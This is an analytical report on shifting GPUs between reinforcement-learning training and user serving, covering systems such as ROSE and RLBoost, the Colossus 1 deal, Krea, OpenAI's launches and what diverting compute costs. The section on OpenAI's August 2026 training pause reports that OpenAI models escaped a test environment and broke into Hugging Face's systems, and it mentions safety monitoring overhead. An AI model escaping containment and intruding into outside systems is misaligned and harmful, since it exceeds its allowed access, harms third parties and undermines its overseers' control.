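ROSE avoids reloading by sharing memory between the two models. Each needs room for its KV cache, and they arrange their caches differently. ROSE gives each one a fixed range of virtual addresses and moves physical memory between them as needed, typically in 2-megabyte blocks. It also reserves part of the GPU's memory for users, for example 20%. When users' conversations start to fill the reserve, ROSE halves the memory allowed for rollouts, stops the affected ones and sends them to other GPUs. The rollouts can't get that memory back until the next training step, which keeps the allocation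 from swinging back and forth.

The GPU keeps a rollout's cached text for only about 10 seconds after its last use, which is usually enough because most environments reply within that time. Caching matters for these tasks because the model has to read a growing history every time it acts. In the researchers' measurements, the tokens the model read made up 77% to 86% of all tokens.

Users also come first for computing time. Before running any rollout tokens, ROSE calculates how long it can delay the users who are waiting. For a user who hasn't yet received a first token, the spare time is:

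spare time = arrival time + target wait − current time − expected time to read the prompt

Suppose the target is 500 milliseconds, a request arrived 100 milliseconds ago, and its prompt will take 150 milliseconds to read. ROSE then has 250 milliseconds to spare. It makes a similar calculation for users who are partway through receiving an answer. On each GPU, ROSE runs rollout work only if it fits in the most urgent user's spare time. It reads long rollout histories in pieces of about 512 tokens, so that no piece delays a user for long. If a rollout makes no progress for about two seconds, ROSE moves it elsewhere.

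The new weights reach the serving GPUs through a relay. Each training GPU uploads only its own part of the model, and each serving GPU downloads only the parts it needs. Sending only the changes to the weights cut the transfer time for a 32-billion-parameter model from 96 seconds to 21 on a 200-gigabit link, and from 584 seconds to 89 on a 1-gigabit link.

### ROSE's results and limits

The researchers trained models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights on simple games and household tasks described in text. The training run for the smaller model had 16 dedicated GPUs and could borrow up to 16 from serving. The run for the larger model had 48 and could borrow up to 64.

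| Compared with | 8-billion-weight model | 32-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on the model's own GPUs | 1.31 times the throughput | 1.46 times |
| Training that discards uninformative attempts | 1.42 times | 3.31 times |
| Asynchronous training with AReaL | 1.44 times | 2.69 times |

The gain was largest for the method that discards uninformative attempts. In one test, this method needed up to 5.7 times the normal batch, and such peak demand is hard to meet with a fixed set of GPUs. Final scores were nearly the same with and without borrowed GPUs.

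ROSE had more GPUs than the systems it beat, so the table doesn't show that it used each one better. In another test, the 8-billion-weight model had eight dedicated GPUs for rollouts. Adding 16 shared serving GPUs tripled the total but made rollouts only 1.69 times as fast. On average, each borrowed GPU added about a third as much speed as a dedicated one. With four borrowed GPUs, each added about half as much. A few long rollouts probably limited the speedup in both cases, because extra machines do little to shorten them.

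In ROSE's main tests, serving stayed within its latency targets, but the targets were generous. For the larger served model, 99% of users had to get each new token within 450 milliseconds on average, or about two tokens a second, whereas DeepSeek's users got 20 to 22 tokens a second in early 2025. The measured time was 398 milliseconds with rollouts, compared with 313 on ServerlessLLM without them, so users probably did notice some delay. Doubling the traffic to the smaller model raised its time to 150.1 milliseconds, just over the 150-millisecond target, and made rollouts take 15% longer. A company that promises fast answers would have less spare GPU time for rollouts.

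Larger models would also take up more of the shared memory. Suppose 32 H800s, with about 2.6 terabytes of memory, serve a trillion-weight model at 4 bits. The weights take up 0.5 terabytes, leaving about 2 for conversations, and a second model of the same size for rollouts would reduce that to 1.5. The lab could spare the memory at quiet times. But ROSE hasn't been tried at that scale, and its transfer system doesn't yet support models whose experts are spread over many GPUs.

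### Machines that can disappear

Cloud companies rent out spare machines at a discount but can take them back at any time. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such machines for rollouts and keeps the learner on a reserved cluster. The paper estimates that an H100 costs about $10.50 an hour when reserved and $2.70 when the provider can take it back.

Losing a machine partway through a rollout does not have to waste much work. RLBoost collects each token as soon as the model produces it, so if a machine is lost, another can process the text so far and continue. The same method lets RLBoost move rollouts from overloaded machines to idle ones.

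New machines can join at any point in a training step. The learner's servers keep a copy of the latest weights in ordinary memory, and each new machine downloads it and starts work without interrupting the others. The learner's own GPUs generate rollouts at the start of every step, while the remote machines fetch new weights. They then pass their unfinished rollouts to the remote machines and switch to learning. RLBoost adjusts how long the learner's GPUs spend generating as machines come and go. If no remote machines remain, the reserved cluster does all the generation and learning.

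Unlike Composer 2, RLBoost trains synchronously, so every rollout comes from the current weights. In tests on mathematics problems with models of 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, throughput was 1.66, 1.97 and 1.51 times that of the reserved GPUs alone, and each dollar paid for 28% to 49% more training. The researchers used only one or two reserved servers with eight H100s each, and they replayed a real record of cloud machine availability on machines that nobody was going to withdraw.

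Gao and colleagues compared ROSE with a stronger version of RLBoost that they built. This version lost about 7% of its GPU time to withdrawn machines, while ROSE lost less than 1% and finished its rollouts 1.20 to 1.26 times as fast. The comparison covers one two-hour period of unstable supply for each model, so RLBoost would probably do better with steadier machines.

The machines that a provider can take back from RLBoost have two H100s each, enough for one copy of a 32-billion-weight model. A copy of a trillion-weight model would span many such machines and stop whenever the provider took one back. RLBoost also sends the full weights every time. Sending a terabyte of weights over its 50-gigabit links would take nearly three minutes for each new copy, which is acceptable if a machine is available for hours but wasteful if it is available for only ten minutes.

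### Rollouts over the public internet

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, May 2025) reported the first RL run to train a 32-billion-weight model on machines spread around the world. The company Prime Intellect let anyone contribute machines. Miahi and Belilovsky report that sending the full 62 gigabytes of weights to the machines generating rollouts took 14 minutes per round on average.

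INTELLECT-2 still appears to be the largest published RL run on machines contributed by the public. Prime Intellect has since released a larger model, INTELLECT-3, with 106 billion weights. However, Sacra's *Prime Intellect* describes that model's RL as running on 512 H200 GPUs and doesn't mention outside contributors.

Newer work has made reinforcement learning over the internet more practical, though the runs are not much bigger. Miahi and Belilovsky ran their method over the public internet and cut the data sent for each weight update by a factor of more than 100. For a model with 7 billion weights, they calculate that a link of 0.2 gigabits a second would keep the GPUs busy 90% of the time. Sending full copies of the weights would require 20 gigabits a second to do the same.

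Ruan and colleagues put the learner in the United States and the rollout machines in Canada, connected by a link of 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second, and also tested sites in Asia, Europe and Australia. In each region, one machine receives the new weights and passes them to its neighbours, so adding machines doesn't add long-distance traffic. If a machine doesn't return its rollout by the task's deadline, another machine gets the task. The system came within 8.91% of the throughput the researchers calculated for a single well-connected data centre. Their largest model had 14 billion weights, and they say they lacked the GPUs to test a very large mixture-of-experts model.

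| System | Largest model | Machines generating rollouts | Weights sent at each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | Three or four distant clusters, including some serving GPUs | Changes only, a few gigabytes |
| ROSE | 32 billion | Up to 64 GPUs that were also serving users | Changes only |
| RLBoost | 32 billion | Cloud machines that the provider can withdraw | Full copy |
| AuroraRL | 14 billion | Up to 12 GPUs, in as many as four regions | Changes only, 202 megabytes for 8 billion weights |
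| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Machines contributed by the public | Full copy, 62 gigabytes |

### Obstacles at frontier scale

Distance between the learner and the rollout machines is no longer a serious obstacle to RL with a trillion-weight model. Composer 2 shows this in a commercial run, and the smaller experiments show why it works. The evidence for using busy or unreliable machines is weaker because ROSE and RLBoost used models about a thirtieth of that size. Their scheduling works, but a lab would have to rebuild it for models that need dozens of GPUs per copy.

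The learner still needs a good cluster. Cassano says Cursor couldn't spread it around the world, and Cursor later arranged to use the Colossus supercomputer because a shortage of compute was holding back its training. Miahi and Belilovsky offer a possible way to divide the learner between sites. They combined DiLoCo with their method of omitting changes too small to register, and the sites exchanged data only once every eight steps. For a model with 7 billion weights, each exchange shrank from 30.5 gigabytes to 1.8, and the results matched those of ordinary DiLoCo. They say this was the first demonstration of DiLoCo for RL on language models. Nobody has published a similar run with a frontier model.

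A varying supply of rollouts also makes it hard to choose the learner's size. If a lab borrows enough GPUs at night to double the number of rollouts, a learner sized for the daytime can't use them all, and one sized for the night is partly idle during the day. RLBoost refuses extra machines once generation would take less time than learning. A frontier lab could instead move some of the training cluster's GPUs from generation to learning at night, but the learner would then have to change size twice a day without losing much time.

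A lab's gain also depends on generation's share of RL compute. Cassano argues that people overestimate this share because they use inefficient inference software. He says a lab theoretically needs only one GPU for generation for every three used for learning, or a quarter of the total. At that ratio, moving all generation to the serving fleet and using the freed GPUs for learning would make RL run 1.33 times as fast. If generation took 63% of chip time, a typical figure in published measurements, the same move would make RL run 2.7 times as fast. Few labs are likely to use their chips as fully in generation as Cassano's ratio assumes, so the gain for most is probably between these two figures.

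## What labs have moved after product launches

Cursor borrowed GPUs that were serving its previous coding model and used them for training, a move few companies have publicly described. The better-known moves were from training to serving, after a popular launch left a lab without enough capacity for all its users. Labs seldom publish how many machines they move in either direction, and several of the cases below rest on a sentence or two from an executive.

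| Date | Company | Direction | What moved | Amount and speed | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Research to serving | Research compute, for image generation | Unpublished | Two named executives |
| March to April 2026 | OpenAI | Serving to unknown uses | Machines that ran the video product Sora | Amount unpublished; a matter of weeks | The company for the closure, the press for the reason |
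| May 2026 | SpaceX and Anthropic | Training to serving | The Colossus 1 data centre | Over 220,000 GPUs within a month | Both companies; an unnamed source for part of the reason |
| 2026 | Krea | Serving to training and back | Krea's own cluster | Up to the whole cluster, automatically | A named engineer |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Training paused, no known transfer | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | The company |
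| September 2026 | OpenAI | Sign-ups paused, no known transfer | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported | About a week after launch | A named executive |

### OpenAI's image generator

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users flooded it with requests for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Within three days, chief executive Sam Altman announced temporary limits on its use, writing, "Our GPUs are melting" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*). He added that free users would soon get three images a day.

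In May, Altman said OpenAI's other measures had included borrowing compute from research and slowing down some features (Okemwa, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect...*). OpenAI had also delayed the image generator for free users. Altman said he had never seen a company face such an influx, and that making an image is "not exactly like a low compute task".

Okemwa paraphrases the part about borrowing compute, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later described it in his own words. At the end of 2025, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* covered a video in which Brockman said OpenAI had decided to "take a bunch of compute from research and move it to our deployment", which he called "sacrificing the future for the present". He also said demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest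 in research.

Neither man said how many GPUs OpenAI moved, how quickly, or when they returned to research. "Research" could mean GPUs in the middle of a large training run, or machines running small experiments, which a lab can interrupt with much less loss. The move probably needed little engineering, because machines can join a serving fleet one replica at a time.

How much computing research loses depends on how much is diverted and for how long. Suppose OpenAI diverted a third of its research compute for six weeks. Research would have lost two weeks' computing, plus the time to restart interrupted jobs. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *ghiblification is good actually* agreed that the craze might slow OpenAI's frontier work, but expected a delay of at most a year because the company was building new data centres. Even a delay of a few months would require a much larger diversion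 than in this example, or demand that never fell back.

Altman and Brockman were also arguing for more data centres. Altman concluded that "more compute means we can give you more AI", and Gizmodo suspected that Brockman was partly making excuses for falling behind Google. They had a motive to stress the shortage, but less reason to invent a loan of compute that had set back their own research.

### Colossus 1

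The largest known conversion of a training site to serving was at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had used it to train its Grok models. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month.

Anthropic needed the computers in its SpaceX deal to serve its users. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that the company had been rationing access to Claude. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said the deal was meant to raise subscribers' limits. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, quoted by Techopedia, said the company would start ramping up Claude inference on Colossus "in the next few days".

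On the day the Colossus 1 deal was announced, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits of its coding tool, Claude Code, on most paid plans. It also stopped lowering those limits at peak hours for individual subscribers. Most of the new machines could not have been running yet. Other compute deals helped make the early increase possible, so the new limits don't measure how much Colossus 1 contributed.

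Epoch AI estimates that the site's GPUs are equivalent to 276,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could in principle do the computation for a training run the size of Kimi K2's in about seven hours. SpaceX therefore had reasons other than a lack of computing power for giving up the site. Musk gave one, writing that "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2", a newer site (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

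The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* gives a less flattering explanation. It relies on a Bloomberg report and names nobody at SpaceX for this explanation. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models across Colossus 1 and two other sites, but the links between them were too slow and the network in Memphis was ageing. Colossus 1 also has several generations of Nvidia chips, so in a synchronous run the newer chips would have to wait for the older ones. Tom's Hardware also makes this point about mixed chips, citing a report from the investment company Mirae Asset.

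Distance was probably not the main problem. The other sites are more than 10 miles away, but a signal crosses 10 miles of fibre in about 80 microseconds, which hardly matters if the sites exchange gradients once every few seconds. Too little bandwidth or old switches could cause much longer delays. These faults and the mixed chips matter little for serving, because Anthropic can run each replica of Claude on one kind of chip.

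SpaceX also had less need to serve Grok. The Next Web reports that monthly downloads of the app fell from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April. The night before Anthropic's announcement, xAI told customers it would shut down Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models on 15 May. Willison asks whether xAI had been serving those models from Colossus 1. If it had, Anthropic's users displaced some of xAI's, but nobody has confirmed this.

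Anthropic had rented more compute than its May announcement suggested. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the capacity agreed that month at about 325,000 GPUs, so roughly 100,000 of them must be outside Colossus 1. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the rest are in Colossus 2 and the capacity ramps up over May and June. The two companies kept signing and amending contracts until October, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), and by December the monthly fee is due to be about 2.5 times the amount first disclosed. The total is therefore probably well above 325,000 GPUs by now. Anthropic both trains and runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, so it could use these machines for either.

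凤凰网 reports that Musk said in November 2026 that SpaceX would gladly take the machines back, and notes that they could then go to Grok or to other customers. Colossus 1 would still have mixed chips, and unless SpaceX had upgraded the network, the site would be no better for frontier training than before. The GPUs in Colossus 2 would be more useful for frontier training because, according to Tom's Hardware, the newer site is built entirely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

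There is much less public evidence about Google and Meta. Google agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). The deal suggests Google was short of capacity, but it doesn't show whether Google moved any of its own machines between training and serving. Neither company appears to have described such a move around a launch.

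### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI prepared for a shortage before it released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company at first gave access only to a handful of business customers, to allow time to add capacity. It then opened the model to paying users. On 9 September its head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, called demand "unprecedented" and warned that the company might pause new subscriptions. The next day it stopped selling its $200-a-month plan to new customers and to existing customers who wanted to upgrade.

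Sottiaux said the $200 plan put the most strain on OpenAI's systems and that the company had wanted "the smallest step" that would keep access as broad as possible. The plan allows 20 times as much use as the cheaper Plus plan, so if customers use their full allowances, turning away one $200 subscriber saves as much capacity as turning away 20 Plus subscribers. Existing subscribers kept the $200 plan.

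OpenAI had done something similar in November 2023, when it paused sign-ups for Plus after a surge in use following its first developer conference. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Despite that growth, the company ran short again because it had many more users and each could use more compute. Astra can operate a desktop computer through long tasks, and OpenAI told users that it could use up their allowances faster than the previous flagship model.

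Sottiaux also wrote that OpenAI was "pulling all the levers possible" and adding capacity. He might have meant new data centres, rented machines, more efficient software or machines borrowed from research again. The Astra launch is good evidence of rationing, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI moved machines.

### Products that labs closed or cut back

OpenAI has also freed serving capacity by closing Sora, a video generator whose app it launched with the Sora 2 model in September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026 because it consumed too much compute, but a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) states that the product was unavailable from 26 April. If OpenAI decided in March, closing the service completely took between four and eight weeks.

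It isn't clear where Sora's GPUs went. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of wider cuts to "side projects" that used many servers. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz described the closure as a shift from consumer products towards business and coding when he asked about it, and Brockman talked about the progress he expected from text models. Better text models require training, but a business and coding product also needs machines to serve it. OpenAI could have split the GPUs between the two, and has not published how it used them. The Information's title also suggests that the company didn't intend to give up video for good.

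SpaceX made a similar cut but did not move the capacity to its own training. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk sidelined projects such as Grok Imagine, an image and video generator, while SpaceX rented GPUs to the two companies. Musk also warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs. Closing or shrinking a product therefore frees machines for whichever use the company values most, which may be serving another lab's users.

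### How Krea moves users off its training cluster

Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, is the clearest case of training displacing serving. It trained its Krea 2 model on thousands of GPUs in one main cluster, which also serves its users. Menezes (2026), in *Infra behind Krea 2*, explains how the company gives training first claim on the machines:

1. A researcher submits a training job, which waits in a queue until enough GPUs are available to start the whole job together.
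2. The scheduler stops serving processes on the GPUs that the training job needs, because training has a higher priority.
3. Monitoring software detects that the local GPUs are full and opens a "virtual node", which looks to the scheduler like one more machine in the cluster.
4. The scheduler places new serving processes on the virtual node. Krea's software chooses an outside provider, partly by price, and starts the processes there.
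5. After the training job ends, the software closes the virtual node to new processes and shuts down the outside copies a few at a time, while the scheduler starts replacements on local GPUs.

Moving out can happen all at once, but moving back has to be gradual. Menezes rejected shutting down all of Krea's outside copies together because it might have taken the whole service offline. He describes the arrangement as seamless for users but gives no figures for how long a move takes or how many requests it delays.

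Even with the whole cluster available, Krea's large pretraining runs lasted less than eight hours between crashes, mostly because of communication faults between servers. Krea saved about a terabyte of training state every 20 to 30 minutes, and each save took less than 30 seconds. It also asked its provider to replace any GPU that ran hotter than about 78 degrees. Its serving software still ran on GPUs that, like Amazon's grey nodes, were unfit for training.

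Krea started with a cluster built for training and serves users from it when researchers don't need it. It has never had to turn scattered serving machines into a training cluster, which is harder. Krea can also easily move its serving work elsewhere, because image models are much smaller than the largest language models and outside providers can supply enough GPUs for a company of its size.

If a frontier lab with hundreds of thousands of serving GPUs wanted to clear even half of them for training, it could probably find outside capacity for only a fraction of the displaced users and would have to limit or turn away the rest. Anthropic had to take over an entire data centre from a competitor to relieve its own shortage. In June 2026, Brockman said there would not be "enough compute in the world to satisfy all the demand", according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

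### OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

A pause in training could in principle free machines for serving. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was about to release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Its largest planned frontier run was still on hold. The reasons were security and safety, not a shortage of compute. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and on 7 August Astra had done worryingly well in hacking tests.

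OpenAI used some of its compute to run smaller training jobs and evaluate its new safeguards. Fortune (2026) adds that other research and work on customer products continued. Neither report mentions OpenAI moving the idle training machines to its serving fleet.

The timing would have suited a move of GPUs from training to serving, since Astra went on sale about two weeks after the announcement and soon ran short of capacity. Machines set aside for generating rollouts could have served users with little change. But OpenAI may have kept the GPUs ready for training to resume, or given them to other researchers. The run may also not have started before it was put on hold, in which case its machines may have been used for other work all along.

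The new safeguards also used some compute. OpenAI said its monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. At that rate, a fixed number of machines would do about 17% less training when it is monitored.

### What labs do before they move machines

A lab that runs short of serving capacity can reduce demand in several ways or free more machines. The table lists these options roughly from mildest to most drastic, with the two ways of freeing machines last. No lab has published such a sequence as its policy.

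| Measure | Example | What the lab gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model to a few customers first | Astra | Early sales |
| Limit how much each customer can use | ChatGPT images; Claude Code at peak hours | Some use by existing customers |
| Delay features or free access | ChatGPT images | Growth in users |
| Stop accepting new subscribers | ChatGPT Plus in 2023; the $200 plan in 2026 | New revenue |
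| Take compute from research | ChatGPT images | Progress on future models |
| Close a product | Sora | The product and its users |

Labs impose usage limits early because they can introduce them almost at once, adjust them daily and remove them without repairing anything. Limits can also reduce demand substantially. Suppose demand is 30% above capacity, and a tenth of users account for 60% of it. Limits that halved those users' usage would bring total demand down to 91% of capacity without affecting the other nine-tenths of users.

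A lab can also answer some requests with a smaller or older model. Users have a reason to switch themselves when the newest model uses up their allowance faster. The lab can also make its software more efficient. Altman said the 2025 image limits would last while OpenAI did this for its image generator. Doubling the number of images each GPU makes increases output as much as doubling the number of GPUs.

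OpenAI limited access to Astra before it paused sign-ups, but nobody has said whether the company borrowed compute from research in March 2025 before or after it limited image generation. Even if it borrowed the compute first, the extra machines weren't enough to avoid the limits.

### What rationing can and can't reveal

When OpenAI stopped selling its $200-a-month subscription to new customers, it evidently couldn't or didn't want to free enough machines to serve them. It might already have moved every research machine that could run Astra, and the rest might have lacked the right software or been in the wrong place. Or OpenAI might have valued the research more than the subscriptions. The shortage could also have been in something other than accelerators, such as the ordinary processors that support long tasks.

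Each reason implies something different about how fungible the company's compute was, and outsiders can't tell which one applied without knowing how many GPUs OpenAI was using for serving and research before and after the launch, and how busy those GPUs were. Limits on users reveal even less about a move from serving to training, because a lab that quietly took 10% of its serving fleet for a training run would impose the same limits as one with 10% more demand.

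Most of the public cases are moves from training to serving, for reasons that have little to do with how often labs move machines each way. A serving shortage affects millions of people within hours, so executives have to explain it, and the explanation helps them argue for more data centres. Users may not notice when a lab moves serving machines to training while demand is low, as DeepSeek does nightly, and labs have competitive reasons to keep training plans secret. Launches also surprise labs more often than training runs do. A lab that plans a run months ahead can reserve machines for it instead of taking them from users.

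Part of the imbalance is probably real, because a training cluster can usually serve models but a serving fleet often can't train them. The public cases fit this pattern but are too few to measure it. No company has publicly described taking a large part of a live serving fleet for a frontier pretraining run at short notice.

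## Revenue, contracts and ownership as limits on moving compute

A lab may have serving machines with the right chips, network and software for training and still be unable to use them for training. The machines earn money by serving, customers may have paid in advance for their output, and some of the machines may belong to a cloud company with its own plans for them.

### What a month of diversion costs

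Suppose a lab moves 100,000 accelerators from serving to training for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. The simplest way to price this is by the rent for similar machines. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives two hourly rents for an Nvidia B200 in early December 2026: $8.92 from the price-index company Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis. At those rates, the month would cost $642 million or $477 million.

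The alternative is to count the revenue the machines would have earned. Labs don't publish revenue per chip-hour, but Anthropic's share prospectus allows a rough estimate. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, so each dollar spent on serving brought in about $6.80. If a chip-hour cost Anthropic $3, that chip-hour brought in about $20. The $3 is an assumption, slightly above the $2.40 implied by contracts Ontiveros and colleagues described in late 2025. Under those contracts, 8,000 GPUs cost over $500 million for three years. At $20 per chip-hour, the lab would lose $1.44 billion in revenue.

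Rent is the right measure of what it costs a lab to divert machines from serving to training if the lab can rent replacements immediately, because it then keeps its users and pays only for the extra machines. When demand exceeds supply, there are no replacements to rent, and the lab loses the sales. It also saves very little, since it pays for the diverted machines whether they serve or train. Labs have been short of compute for much of the past few years. Friar (2026) wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI's revenue had closely followed its compute since 2023 and that more compute would have brought faster growth. Albergotti (2026) still saw signs of a shortage in September 2026, in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*. If a lab has idle machines, diverting them costs it at most the rent they could have earned.

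The $20 estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. It is an average, and a lab would divert machines from its least valuable work first, such as free use. Prices have also changed since June. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, B200 rents have risen 48% since late August and Anthropic's token prices have fallen 49%. If each chip still produced as many tokens as before, it would now earn about $10 an hour.

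OpenAI's figures for 2025 give a much lower result. Friar reports annualised revenue of over $20 billion on about 1.9 gigawatts. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, as in a Fairwater building, 1.9 gigawatts would power about 950,000 GPUs, each earning an average of $2.40 an hour. If only half of them served users, that half earned an average of $4.80 an hour each.

| Basis | Per chip-hour | 100,000 chips for 30 days |
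|---|---|---|
| B200 rent, according to SemiAnalysis | $6.62 | $477 million |
| B200 rent, according to Ornn | $8.92 | $642 million |
| Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, if a chip-hour cost it $3 | About $20 | $1.44 billion |
| The same, with token prices halved | About $10 | $720 million |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025, if half its GPUs served users | About $4.80 | $346 million |

### Commitments to customers

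About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, so its revenue would fall at once if it served them less.

Anthropic has been trying to move these customers to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in return for cheaper tokens. By June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn. These contracts make income more predictable, but Anthropic has to keep enough machines to provide what it has sold.

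Some customers buy reserved capacity. For example, Microsoft sells provisioned throughput units on Azure, which Nadella mentioned in his interview with Patel. These units set aside a fixed amount of a model's output for one customer. The machines behind them may be lightly used at night, but the operator can lend them only if it can return them as soon as that customer sends requests. Business contracts also often promise a level of availability, such as 99.9%, which allows only 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The usual penalty for missing it is a credit on the customer's bill, which may cost the lab much less than losing the customer.

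A lab would therefore probably take capacity from individual subscribers first, since it can change their limits more freely, as Anthropic did with its peak-hour limits in spring 2026. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) points out that such rationing is risky while Google and OpenAI are competing for the same customers.

If one lab's service slowed down, software could send users' requests to a competitor without the users doing anything. Nadella described a setting in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, that chooses a model for each task and could spread work over several companies' models. Some of the redirected work might not come back when the lab's service recovered. In the $1.44 billion example, if 5% of the lost revenue never returned, the lab would lose another $72 million a month, or $864 million over the following year.

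### Machines that a cloud company controls

A lab that rents whole servers can usually decide whether to use them for training or serving. But cloud companies also run labs' models on their own machines and sell the output to their customers, and the lab does not control how those machines are used.

Under the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft that Nadella described in November 2025, OpenAI could run ChatGPT on any cloud, but its API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, had to run on Microsoft's Azure. Ontiveros and colleagues expected this requirement to last until 2032. Microsoft has rights to the model weights, so it also sells OpenAI's models through its own service, Foundry, at prices it sets. OpenAI can't use the Microsoft servers running GPT models for Foundry customers for its own training runs. Counting every machine that runs OpenAI's models therefore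 overestimates how many OpenAI could divert to training.

Anthropic also depends heavily on cloud companies. It has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and will owe much of that even if its customers use less, so it has a reason to find other work for machines that its users don't need. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres, where it could choose a network suitable for both serving and training.

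### Microsoft's case for a fungible fleet

Nadella wants machines that can do many kinds of work, partly because models and chips change. A data centre built around one model's design may suit the next model badly, and he warned that a single breakthrough could make its whole network layout obsolete. Nvidia's later racks also need much more power and cooling, so he would rather add capacity steadily than buy several gigawatts of one generation and spend four or five years paying it off.

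Nadella also wants a variety of customers and locations. A business customer who uses a model on Azure usually needs storage and databases too, and he expects much of Microsoft's profit to come from these. Hosting one large lab would bring in less of this business and leave Microsoft dependent on that lab.

The case for dedicated hardware is that it can produce tokens more cheaply. Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. The choice depends partly on how often dedicated machines would be idle. If DeepSeek's servers could only have served users, the company would have paid for its peak of 278 servers day and night while using about 227 on average, which raises the cost of each useful hour by 23%. It could therefore have justified paying up to 23% more for fungible servers if the night-time work was worth its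 cost.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip easily passes this test when power is scarce, because its advantage in work per watt over Nvidia's Blackwell systems is well above 23%. When money is the constraint, it has almost no advantage over Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, which can train models as well as serve them.

### SemiAnalysis's criticism and Nadella's answers

Ontiveros and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, argue that Microsoft lost a great deal of business by changing course. They estimate that it paused over 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that it would have built by 2028, and competitors took over many of the sites it gave up. Oracle signed contracts with OpenAI worth over $420 billion, from which they expect Oracle to earn about $150 billion in gross profit. Microsoft then ran short of capacity and had to rent GPUs from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI hardware. They also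 blame the loss of OpenAI's business on slow construction, a problem unrelated to fungibility.

Some doubt that a serving fleet needs machines near its users, since long AI tasks can tolerate network delay and ByteDance has trained video models as far away as Arizona. On this view, a cloud company should build wherever it can get power soonest.

Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, put several of these points to Nadella during the interview. Nadella replied that it made no sense for Microsoft to host a single model company on contracts of limited length. He said he might want the missing 3.5 gigawatts in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates, and might not want all of it in 2027. He saw nothing wrong with renting from neoclouds when they had machines ready and Microsoft had customers to use them.

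The shortages of 2026 suggest that SemiAnalysis was right about near-term demand, because Microsoft could probably have sold much of the capacity it didn't build. It is too early to say whether large contracts with one lab were the better long-term business. The Information, as quoted by Parekh, reports that JPMorgan expects AI chip shipments to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If rents fall as a result, owners with only one big customer will be more exposed than owners with many.

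Ontiveros and colleagues concede that the fungible fleet could pay off. An H100 that its owner has already paid for costs only $0.30 to $0.40 an hour to run, so a company with varied customers might keep old GPUs profitable for longer. But the flexibility belongs to Microsoft, and it doesn't help a lab that wants to use a server for training if Microsoft can easily move that server to another customer.

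### Renting between developers

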